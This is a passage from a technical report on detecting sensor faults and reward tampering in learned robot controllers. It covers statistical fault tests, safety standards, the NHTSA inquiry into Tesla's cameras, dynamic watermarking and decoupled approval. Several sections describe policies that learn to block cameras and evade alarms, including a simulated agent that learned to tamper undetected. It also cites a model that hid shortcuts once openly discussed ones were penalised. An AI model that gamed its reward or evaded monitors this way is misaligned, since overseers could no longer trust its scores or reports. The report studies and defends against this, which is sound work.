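and raises an alarm when G passes a threshold h. The allowance a is usually half the shift that the engineer wants to catch, here 0.25. When nothing is wrong, z averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling G back down. When the residual has shifted by 0.5, G rises by 0.25 per reading on average. A second total with the sign of z reversed catches drift in the other direction.

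With a threshold of h = 22, the cumulative sum test also gives about one false alarm a day, but it detects the drift in the example after about a minute, by which time the measurement is off by roughly 0.6 mm. Lowering h to 8 cuts the average delay in detecting a steady shift of half a standard deviation from about 85 readings to 29, but false alarms then occur about every 74 seconds. The cumulative sum test is slower to detect sudden faults. After a jump of six standard deviations, G takes about four readings to reach 22, while the single-reading test usually raises an alarm at once. Engineers can run both tests on the same residuals.

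Even the cumulative sum misses very slow drift. If δ/K is smaller than the allowance, G keeps falling back towards zero. In the example, this happens with any drift below 0.0005 mm per reading, which can still add up to almost 18 mm in an hour. To catch slower drift, the software has to compare the camera's readings with something the filter can't adjust, such as a reference object.

### Learned anomaly detectors

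Engineers can train a network to recognise normal readings when the relationships between sensors are too complicated to write down. A common design, the autoencoder, compresses a short window of readings from many sensors into a few numbers, then reconstructs the window from them. Because it is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct faulty data badly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score, and the engineer sets the alarm threshold using scores from normal data not used in training.

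An autoencoder can detect faults that nobody listed in advance, such as a motor current slightly too high for the speed of its joint. It also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as a new object, a different floor or a faster movement. If a sensor was already faulty when the engineers collected the training data, the network learns to treat the fault as normal. Some networks also reconstruct faulty readings almost as well as good ones. Unlike the chi-square test, an autoencoder has no formula for its false-alarm rate, so the engineer has to measure that rate in conditions like those the robot will meet.

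Test scores for these detectors can overstate how reliable their alarms are in daily use. Suppose a detector for blocked lenses catches 95% of blocked images and wrongly flags 2% of clear ones. In a test set where half the images are blocked, 98% of its alarms are correct. On a robot whose lens is blocked in one image out of 1,000, fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct. An engineer who gets about 20 false alarms for each real one is likely to raise the threshold or ignore the warnings.

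### Blocked and dirty lenses

Dirt on a lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a blurred or dark patch that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. A simple detector divides the image into tiles, measures how sharp each tile is and flags those that stay blurred over many frames. It needs movement to work, because a clean camera facing a blank wall produces the same flat tiles as a covered one. Networks that classify tiles as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked can also use the shape and colour of the dirt, but water droplets remain difficult because they distort the view instead of hiding it.

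A lidar can detect some blockages directly. Dirt on its cover reflects the laser pulse, so the sensor registers a surface a few centimetres away or receives no echo from the scene. A missing echo alone is weak evidence of a blockage, because open sky, dark materials and mirror-like surfaces also return little light.

A dirt detector may not flag a robot's own arm when it blocks the camera, because the arm can look sharp, textured and moving. The software can use the joint angles and the camera's calibrated position to calculate which pixels the arm should cover. If the arm covers the target, the software can mark the measurement as unavailable. This method needs an accurate calibration, and it misses any object the robot is holding unless the model includes it.

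These detectors can't recover the hidden view, so a designer still has to decide what reward to give an attempt when a detector reports a blockage.

### Checks on arms, legged robots and drones

Robot arms already carry sensors that can check a force sensor at the wrist. The software calculates the arm's momentum from its joint speeds and adds up the effect of the motors, gravity and the arm's own motion. If the actual momentum differs from the result, something outside the arm must be pushing on it. A standard form of this calculation, the momentum observer, produces an estimate r of the outside torque that follows the true value τ according to

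dr/dt = L(τ − r)

With L set to 50 per second, the estimate covers 63% of a sudden change within 20 milliseconds.

This check helps with the saturated force sensor described earlier. If an arm pushes with 300 N at a distance of 0.5 metres from its shoulder axis, the load on the shoulder is 150 newton-metres. A wrist sensor stuck at 100 N accounts for only 50 of them, and friction can't easily explain the missing 100. The check is better at detecting overload than drift, because a 5 N offset changes the expected load by only 2.5 newton-metres, which friction in the gears can easily hide.

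On a legged robot, software can check the foot switches against the accelerometer. An accelerometer reads close to zero in free flight, and a 10 cm high jump lasts less than 0.3 seconds. If the switches detect no contact for two seconds while the accelerometer averages 1 g, either the switches have failed or the robot is resting on another part of its body. This test would have flagged the simulated robots that walked on their elbows or glided on their hips.

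Drones rely heavily on residual tests, because a bad position reading can cause a crash within seconds. PX4, an open-source autopilot, tests the readings that enter its Kalman filter and ignores those whose residuals are too large. An estimate based on motion sensors alone soon drifts, so after a time limit PX4 can reset its estimate to match the position sensor it had been rejecting. This is sensible if the estimate was wrong, but it can also make PX4 accept bad readings if a sensor fault outlasts the time limit.

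### Diagnostic coverage in industrial standards

The machinery standard ISO 13849 gives designers a way to put a number on fault detection. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = λ_detected / λ_total

The standard classes coverage below 60% as none, from 60% to below 90% as low, from 90% to below 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. It also estimates coverage for common techniques. Monitoring a sensor's response time or signal range is rated at 60%. Comparing duplicate inputs can be rated from 0 to 99%, depending partly on how often the signals change, because two switches both stuck at 0 agree until one of them should read 1.

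To combine components, designers give more weight to those that fail more often. If MTTF is the mean time to a dangerous failure, the average for two sensors is

DC_avg = (DC₁/MTTF₁ + DC₂/MTTF₂) / (1/MTTF₁ + 1/MTTF₂)

If a force sensor has 60% diagnostic coverage and an MTTF of 50 years, and a joint sensor has 99% coverage and an MTTF of 100 years, their average coverage, weighted by failure rate, is 73%. That is still low because the less reliable sensor also has the weaker check. ISO 13849 requires designers to assess shared causes of failure separately, since high coverage on each channel doesn't rule them out.

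The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, generally required robot safety functions to meet performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and to have a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 revision states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly, and its second part incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

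Safety functions include emergency stops and limits on speed or force. A camera that only scores a robot's grasps has no safety function, so a robot can comply with both standards while its reward sensor has no diagnostics. If the same force sensor is used both to limit contact with people and to compute the reward, the required checks also protect the reward, but only against faults that could make the robot dangerous.

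### Sensor checks for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. The regulation's rules on sensing require the system to detect when its sensing range has become too short, but they do not mention blocked or dirty sensors by name.

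The regulation published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires a manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users. The minimum is 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. A car braking at 5 m/s², the deceleration used to calculate the higher minimums, needs 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, which leaves about half a second to react. The system must also adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range. Under the regulation's table, a car whose range has dropped from 150 to 75 metres in fog should go no faster than 90 km/h.

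This works only if the system has an accurate measure of its current range, so the regulation requires continuous self-checks. One example it gives is confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started. That check would catch a lens that was covered in mud overnight, but not mud that landed ten minutes into the drive, so a manufacturer needs other checks to meet the requirement at all times. The regulation also requires a strategy for detecting weather that shortens the range, and evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the range below the minimum during the system's lifetime.

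When the system detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the rules, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins stopping the car, but normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in that time, more than twice the required detection range. Under the regulation, the system may slow the car during those seconds, and may begin the stop at once if the failure is severe.

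The regulation may come to cover fewer systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

The rules are looser where a driver has to supervise the car at all times. In Regulation No. 171, which covers these driver-assistance systems, the United Nations accepts that a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions and expects the driver to stay in control. The driver then has to notice what the system misses, and a late warning can leave too little time to act.

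### The US inquiry into Tesla's cameras

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that monitors the road only with cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), introduced software at that point to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. Dropping radar also removed a different kind of sensor, whose readings could have been checked against the cameras'.

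NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, the agency must complete this stage before it can proceed with a recall.

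In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data that the agency believes could have led the company to report too few crashes. Six more incidents are under review.

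These crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because drives in which it warned early and the driver took over would rarely end in a crash and so would rarely reach the investigators. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the missing figures: counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the detector, and the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the warning to the driver.

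In the letter, the agency also asks which updates since April 2023 reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether reducing these false alarms made the software miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because even a perfect detector is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

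Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and the trade-off with false alarms. By early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the inquiry. The case concerns control sensors in ordinary weather, and nothing in it suggests that the software learned to seek out glare or dust.

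### Faults that depend on the outcome

The Tesla case also includes a fault in how crashes are measured. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, leaving Tesla's automatic system with no data. The missing reports are therefore likely to involve more severe crashes than the reports Tesla receives.

Dropping attempts with missing sensor data can make a robot's failure rate look too low. Suppose a robot fails on 100 of 1,000 attempts, and half of those failures unplug the camera that records the result. If the software drops attempts without a picture, it counts 50 failures in 950 attempts, a failure rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. A range check would flag every missing picture, but the calculated failure rate would still be wrong.

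The detection methods above don't account for such cases. They all assume that heat, wear, dirt and weather cause the faults, and that the controller's reward has no influence on when a fault occurs or which way it pushes the reading. The chi-square threshold is valid only if noise has the same distribution whatever the robot gains from an error. Simple voting calculations treat faults as independent, and diagnostic coverage treats failure rates as fixed properties of the hardware. A learned detector's measured error rates hold only while the mix of faults stays the same as in its tests.

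## Telling an accident from a learned behaviour

A policy that learns from a sensor can also influence when that sensor fails. Heat and wear spoil a camera's view on good and bad attempts alike. Once training favours some of these faults, they become more common on the attempts where they raise the reward, and their errors all push the score up. Collecting more episodes averages out accidental errors, but not errors that all raise the score.

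One movement can also affect several sensors. Suppose the reward is the lower of two cameras' scores, and an arm blocks each camera in 5% of episodes. If the blockages are independent, the arm blocks both cameras in 0.25% of episodes. Blocking one camera doesn't raise the reward, because the other still shows that the task failed, but blocking both may produce a high reward. Training then favours postures that block both cameras, so the blockages are no longer independent.

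### Training against an alarm

Engineers might add an alarm for blocked views and give no reward when it goes off. In the earlier invented example, 5% of an arm's attempts fail with the camera blocked and score 0.7. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of these blocked views, which now score 0, while the ones it misses still score 0.7. Under the growth rule from *CRITICHACK*, the shares then change as follows:

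| Strength of optimisation | Blocked, alarm goes off | Blocked, alarm misses it | Share of blocked views caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (before training) | 4.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| k = 2 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 69% |
| k = 5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 21% |

The alarm has not changed, but its 90% detection rate was an average over the initial policy's blocked views, and training has changed which kinds occur. Blocked views have become rarer overall, so the alarm has helped, but by less than the drop in alarms suggests. Alarms have fallen by more than nine tenths, while the blocked views that still earn reward have more than doubled. Residual tests have the same weakness, because an error just below the threshold still earns reward.

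Language models show a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that penalised openly discussed shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Leaving the alarm out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because engineers still select against the alarm by hand if they train twenty policies and keep the one with the fewest alarms.

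### Five tests

When a fault becomes more common during training, the hardware may have worn, the robot may cause the fault as a by-product of doing its task better, or the reward may favour the fault itself. Engineers can separate these explanations with five tests:

1. Compare fault rates before and after training. Save a copy of the initial policy, then run it and the trained policy in random order on the same robot, with learning switched off. A loose mount then affects both policies equally.
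2. Compare the measured reward of faulty and clean episodes, separately for each kind of task.
3. Run another policy on the same hardware. It should do the task about equally well but never have trained on this sensor's score. A hand-written script may be good enough.
4. Restore the sensor and replay the task. Repair the sensor or move it to where the fault can't occur, repeat the recorded commands from the faulty episodes, and score them again.
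5. Score a random sample of episodes with a held-out sensor, and compare the results with the measured reward.

All five require someone to label the faults by the same rule for every policy, without looking at the reward. Using the alarm to label them would undercount the trained policy's faults if training has favoured faults that the alarm misses.

### Blocked views in 45 of 500 episodes

Suppose an arm puts parts in a bin, and a reward model scores each episode from a camera's images. The initial policy blocks the camera in 10 of 500 episodes and the trained policy in 45 of 500. All the numbers in this example are invented. Together, the policies block the view in 55 of 1,000 episodes, or 5.5%. If both had the same underlying rate, the difference between them, measured in standard errors, would be

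z = (0.09 − 0.02) / √(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 4.9

A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a million comparisons. Because the policies ran in random order on the same robot, the result shows that changing the policy raised the rate, by about 4 to 10 percentage points (95% interval).

The calculation treats episodes as independent. If blocked views come in runs of about five, for instance because a part stays wedged under the arm, the episodes provide only as much evidence as about a fifth as many independent ones. Then z drops to about 2.2, and the engineers should collect more data.

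Even a z of 4.9 doesn't show that the reward favoured blocking. A policy that has learned to grasp parts may simply spend more time between the camera and the bin. The second test looks for a gain. Say the blocked episodes average a reward of 0.70 and the clean ones 0.50. That seems to show that blocking pays, but the kind of part could explain the whole difference:

| Part | Blocked episodes | Average reward | Clean episodes | Average reward |
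|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 36 | 0.80 | 182 | 0.80 |
| Small | 9 | 0.30 | 273 | 0.30 |
| All | 45 | 0.70 | 455 | 0.50 |

Large parts are easier to grasp and bring the arm closer to the camera, but blocking the view doesn't improve the robot's score on parts of either size. Many learning algorithms compare the reward for each attempt with the robot's usual reward in the same situation, so comparing attempts on the same kind of part better matches the signal used in training. *CRITICHACK*'s check before training compares average scores in a similar way and can predict a problem, whereas this test is for finding the cause of a change that has already happened.

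For the third test, the engineers run a script that fills the bin about as fast as the trained policy. If the script blocks the camera in 43 of 500 episodes, the task itself probably causes the blocking. If the script blocks it in only 12, the task can be done with a clear view, and something in the training has favoured blocking. Scripts and learned policies move differently, so a better comparison is a second policy that learned the same task from the true outcome. Luo and colleagues used such control policies in simulation, so they could attribute the extra wrong-drawer failures to the reward model.

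The fourth test measures how much the blocked view raised the reward. The engineers move the camera to where the arm can't cover it and replay the commands from the 45 blocked episodes. If the average reward stays near 0.70, the blocked view was not inflating the score. If it falls to 0.25, blocking added about 0.45 per episode. Moving the camera may change scores by itself, so they should replay some clean episodes too. If those drop from 0.50 to 0.48, the estimate shrinks to 0.43. Parts never land in exactly the same place twice, so the engineers need to repeat each replay several times.

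They can then resume training with the camera in its new position. If the blocking movement fades, the old reward was probably sustaining it. If it persists, the movement may help the robot do its task, or the policy may be slow to unlearn a habit, as with the hovering arm earlier.

### Checking with a held-out sensor

The first four tests concern the fault and its effect on the score. A held-out sensor provides separate evidence of the true outcome. For instance, a scale under the bin could show whether a part had landed in it. Suppose the reward model counts 34 of the 45 blocked episodes as successes, but the scale registers a new part in only 9. In a random sample of 100 clean episodes, the reward model counts 52 successes and the scale registers a new part in 50. The false successes are then concentrated in the blocked episodes. Together with the results of the earlier tests, this pattern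 is strong evidence of sensor exploitation.

The sample has to be random because the alarm may miss the episodes that matter most, but it can be small. If the scale confirms all of 149 randomly chosen successes, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the successes are false, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. So a check that is too slow or expensive to use as a reward, such as a person weighing each part, can still work as a held-out measurement.

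The policy gains nothing from errors in a held-out sensor, so training doesn't directly favour them. But two sensors can miss the same failures. If the arm learns to hide failures from one camera, it will also hide many of them from a held-out camera mounted beside it. A scale is a better choice here because it works on a different principle, although a policy could still distort its reading by resting the gripper on the bin.

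A held-out sensor also loses its independence once people use it to choose policies. Suppose engineers test twenty equally good policies on 100 episodes each and keep the one that scores highest on the held-out scale. If each policy's true success rate is 50%, chance moves each result by about 5 percentage points, so the winner will look about 9 points better than it is. Retesting the winner on new episodes corrects this error. But if the engineers repeat the selection over many rounds of training, they may also favour policies that mislead the scale, and they will need another sensor to check for this.

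### A secret signal in the motor commands

Some faults occur in the data path rather than in front of the lens. If a robot pulls a camera cable loose and the software keeps repeating the last image, the picture looks normal but no longer depends on what the robot does. Dynamic watermarking can reveal this fault by adding a small, secret random signal to the motor commands and checking that the sensor readings show its effect.

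The method comes from research on computer attacks. Mo and Sinopoli proposed it in 2009 against replay attacks, in which an intruder feeds old sensor readings to the controller. The Stuxnet malware did this at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, playing 21 seconds of recorded normal readings in a loop while it drove the centrifuges to destructive speeds.

In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) extended the method to false readings of any kind. The method does not distinguish a malicious sensor from a faulty one, so it also applies to robots that no one is attacking.

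A test that checks only a sensor's readings can't catch a good enough fake. *Dynamic Watermarking-based Defense of Transportation Cyber-physical Systems* (Ko, Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2019) gives an example of a sensor that reports the output of a simulation instead of measuring the machine. The simulation uses the same commands and the same amount of random noise as the real machine, so its readings are statistically perfect. Meanwhile, the variance of the machine's true output rises by two thirds.

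In the simplest case, a robot's position x changes according to

x_new = a·x + b·(u + e) + w

where u is the ordinary command, e the secret signal and w a random disturbance. The controller knows a and b and how large w usually is. From each pair of successive readings, z and z_new, it calculates

r = z_new − a·z − b·u

With an accurate sensor, r equals b·e + w. The controller makes two checks. First, it subtracts b·e from r, squares the result and averages over many readings, which should give the variance of w. Second, it squares r and averages over many readings, which should give the variance of b·e plus the variance of w.

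Suppose the disturbance typically moves the robot by 1 mm per step and the secret signal by 0.5 mm, so that their variances are 1 and 0.25 mm². Different kinds of reading then give these averages:

| Readings | First check (mm²) | Second check (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Replayed from an earlier run | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Simulated without the secret signal | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Frozen at the target position | 0.25 | 0 |

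Replayed readings contain the trace of an old secret signal. Subtracting the current signal can't cancel that trace, so it adds 0.25 mm² instead of removing that amount. The frozen readings contain no trace of a secret signal. Every set of false readings fails at least one check.

The checks take time because the averages fluctuate. Over 100 accurate readings, the first average typically varies by about 0.14 mm², so an average of 1.50 mm² stands out clearly. Halving the secret signal reduces the excess from 0.5 to 0.125 mm², and the controller then needs about 16 times as many readings to detect the replay equally well. A larger signal allows faster detection but makes the robot shake more.

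Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that if the readings pass both checks indefinitely, any distortion added to them has zero average power. The proof holds even if all the sensors coordinate to report false readings. It assumes that the motors behave as specified, that the sensors have no access to the secret signal, and that a known linear model describes the machine.

### Why a misleading scene can pass

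If the motors of the hovering hand in OpenAI's 2017 experiment had carried a secret signal, the hand would have trembled slightly and the camera would have recorded the tremble. The readings would have passed both checks even though the hand held nothing. The tremble would have shown that the image responded to the robot's current commands, but not whether the fingers had closed around an object.

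An arm that covers the lens can also pass the checks, because the camera records the arm's own tremble. A cloth would fail them because it doesn't move with the motors. The method also needs a sensor that responds to the secret signal. A working camera that sees only the inside of a bin shows no trace of it while the arm is elsewhere.

Drift can also pass both checks, because the proof limits only the part of the error that changes from one reading to the next. For a robot whose position is the sum of its past movements, a equals 1, so a constant offset cancels when the controller subtracts one reading from the next. If a camera turned by one degree before the checks began, both checks could come out normal while the measured positions stayed wrong.

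### Tests on vehicles and a simulated arm

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, tested the watermark method on a Segway robot driving down a 16-metre hallway. The robot estimated its position from lidar and wheel sensors. In one attack, the researchers replaced all its readings with simulated ones designed to make the residuals look normal. Three standard residual tests, including the chi-square and cumulative-sum tests, raised an alarm on 0 to 3% of time steps, no more often than their false-alarm settings allowed. The watermark test raised an alarm on 95 to 100% of time steps.

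The secret signal raised the robot's average location error from 2.6 to 5.1 cm, but the robot still followed its path. An arm that has to place parts within 5 mm would need a much smaller signal, so detection would take longer.

In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020), Porter, Dey and colleagues adapted the test to vehicles that turn and change speed. A one-tenth-scale rover drove around a 38.8-metre track, and after 15 seconds the researchers began replaying readings from an earlier lap. Over 20 runs, the test detected the attack quickly and consistently, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

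Ko and colleagues' experiment is closer to a robot scored from outside. Ten cameras tracked remote-controlled cars and supplied their positions every 0.1 seconds. When the researchers falsified the position of the leading car in a group of four, the cars collided. A collision-avoidance program checked every command but relied on the same false positions. With the watermark switched on, the controller detected the false readings and stopped the cars before they collided. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) mentions a later implementation on a real autonomous vehicle.

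These systems reduced each sensor's output to a few numbers, such as position and heading. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to whole camera images, though only in simulation. A UR5 arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. One network compressed each image to 64 numbers, and another used the commands, including the secret signal, to predict the next four sets of numbers. A growing mismatch between prediction and image raised the detector's estimated probability of an attack.

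The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none of 30 without it. In a separate test under replay, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 episodes when nothing stopped it, and in none when a high attack probability triggered a stop.

The detector also flagged 6 of 30 clean episodes, a false-alarm rate of 20%. A learned policy chose the size of the secret signal, and part of its reward depended on how far the estimated attack probability was from 50%. That part of the reward was therefore as high for a confident false alarm as for an equally confident correct one. This may have contributed to the false alarms, though the experiment didn't test it.

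In all these experiments, researchers wrote the false readings themselves. The results on physical vehicles are good evidence that a watermark can expose replayed or simulated data. But no policy had learned to spoil a sensor for reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would detect a policy that had.

### Measurement tampering benchmarks

Roger and colleagues built an early set of benchmarks for this problem in 2023, using text rather than robots. Each of the four datasets pairs texts with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a detector has to tell real successes from fake positives.

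One dataset contains programs about a diamond in a vault, and another contains stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories, the system plans to fool the auditor, for example by forging the bank's website. GPT-4 wrote the stories and predicted the results of three inspections: checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. It also judged whether the company had really made the money.

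Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. Detectors train on both without access to the true outcomes in the untrusted part. In the diamond dataset, the trusted part has 5,000 programs. The untrusted part has 20,000, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. The split imitates a system that learns first from human demonstrations, which people understand, and then from rewards, which may make its behaviour harder to follow. A robot's episodes from before and after reward training could form a similar pair, but engineers would first have to remove accidental faults from the earlier set.

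Roger and colleagues scored detectors by their AUROC on real and fake positives only, leaving out obvious failures, the kind that had made Robometer's overall ranking look so good in the drawer task. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. They inserted the mismatches by hand and kept the datasets fixed, so no policy had trained against the detectors they scored.

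## Learning methods that remove the gain from a corrupted reading

A policy can still gain from a corrupted reading that a detector misses. Some researchers have therefore changed the learning rule so that the policy gains nothing by corrupting a reading, even if the corruption goes undetected.

### Tracing the gain through a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent gains by interfering with its reward. In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, starting at the agent's decision and ending at its reward. If a camera scores an arm, the diagram includes these two chains:

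movement → position of the part → image → reward

movement → obstruction of the lens → image → reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a test from this line of work. An agent can gain from controlling a quantity only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision, through that quantity, to the reward. The part's position and the obstruction of the lens both meet this condition, but the reading of a held-out scale under the bin does not, because no arrow leads from it to the reward. The test shows where a gain is possible but not how large it is.

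Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. An agent can change the reward function, which turns inputs into a score, or it can feed that function false inputs, for example by blocking a camera.

For the first kind, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose that the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a gripper's software counts a grasp when the fingers stop more than 1 cm apart, and the robot can overwrite that threshold so that closed fingers count too. Overwriting it raises a plan's score if the robot judges plans by whatever rule will apply later, but not if it judges them by the current rule, which gives no reward for closed fingers. One way to build such an agent is to fit a model of the world and a reward function to recorded data, then train the policy entirely inside the model, where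 its actions can't affect the real reward function.

This does not solve the problem of false inputs. In the tomato-watering task, a plan that ends with the bucket over the agent's head produces a picture full of watered tomatoes, and the current reward function gives that picture the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues describe separate design principles for the two kinds of interference and show that together they remove the incentive for both. A reward based on the tomatoes themselves, rather than the picture, would not reward using the bucket. But a physical robot gets information about the tomatoes only through its sensors, so a false picture can still mislead it.

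### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train an agent that can corrupt its feedback so that the corruption cancels out. The method uses approval, a rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the algorithm only has to maximise the next rating.

In ordinary approval training, the supervisor rates the action that the agent takes. If that action disturbs the channel that carries the rating, the action benefits from its own disturbance. Decoupled approval separates the action taken from the action rated. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

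1. It observes the current state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy π: an action a to carry out and a query k to ask about.
3. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The supervisor rates the query. The true rating is δ(s, k), but the new state may add an error c(s′), so the algorithm receives d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. It changes the policy's parameters θ by α × d × ∇log π(k), where α is the step size and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. A high rating makes the query more likely in future.

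The proof assumes that the error is the same whatever the query. The average update, leaving out α, is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k)]

where E stands for an average. The last term is a product of two separate averages because the error depends on the action taken, and the algorithm draws the query independently of that action. The second of these averages is always zero:

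E[∇log π(k)] = sum over k of π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇(sum over k of π(k)) = ∇1 = 0

The error therefore disappears from the average update, which is the same as it would be with clean ratings.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The honest action has a true rating of 1, and the tampering action has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating that arrives. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of tampering, as in the hovering example at the start of the report, and the policy chooses each action half the time. The slope ∇log π(k) is then +0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about the honest action.

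| Action taken | Query | Rating received | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5.0 |

All four combinations are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, the same as clean ratings would give. In ordinary training the query is always the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur. Their average is +2.25, so the agent learns to tamper.

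The cancellation holds only on average, and single updates in the table range from −5.5 to +5. The learner needs about 220 updates before the average push is as large as its standard error, compared with one update if the ratings are clean. A large corruption can therefore still slow learning a great deal.

The method also has to keep the query and the action independent throughout training, which is harder in Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action. When tampering happens to have the higher estimated value, the agent tampers more and also asks about tampering more, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated ratings without causing them. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving larger updates to queries that the agent rarely makes. In the two-action problem, Q-learning with this correction favoured the honest action more than 80% of the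 time in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval in none. Two algorithms given the same feedback can therefore learn opposite behaviour, which an analysis of the reward alone would not reveal.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

The same group tested the method with neural networks in a simulated 3D world where the agent can physically disturb its own feedback. In this world, described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the software stores each number as the distance between two blocks. At every step, it writes the new feedback by moving one block, and the agent reads the distance.

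The agent can push or throw either block. Moving the block that carries the number spoils only the next reading, because the software then puts that block back. The software keeps measuring from the original position of the other block, the base, so moving the base spoils every later reading. A similar error occurs when someone knocks a camera out of alignment and the stored calibration stays the same.

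In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
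| Reward from the blocks, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from the blocks, so its 6% roughly shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The gradient version of decoupled approval matched that figure.

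Most of the improvement came from approval itself, because an agent that maximises only its next rating has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. The ordinary approval agents mostly collected apples, but when a block lay on their route they picked it up or threw it and then went back to the task. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. In a second task, where the supervisor had been trained to disapprove of tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference.

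Training can defeat an alarm, as it did with the detector in the second row. When tested on an agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results come from favourable conditions. The ratings came from a network that had learned the task from the true reward, so the supervisor was close to ideal. Each agent that learned from approval trained for about 100 million steps, which would take a physical robot almost four months at ten actions a second. The figures for most agents average only two training runs.

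### Why a blocked camera may not cancel

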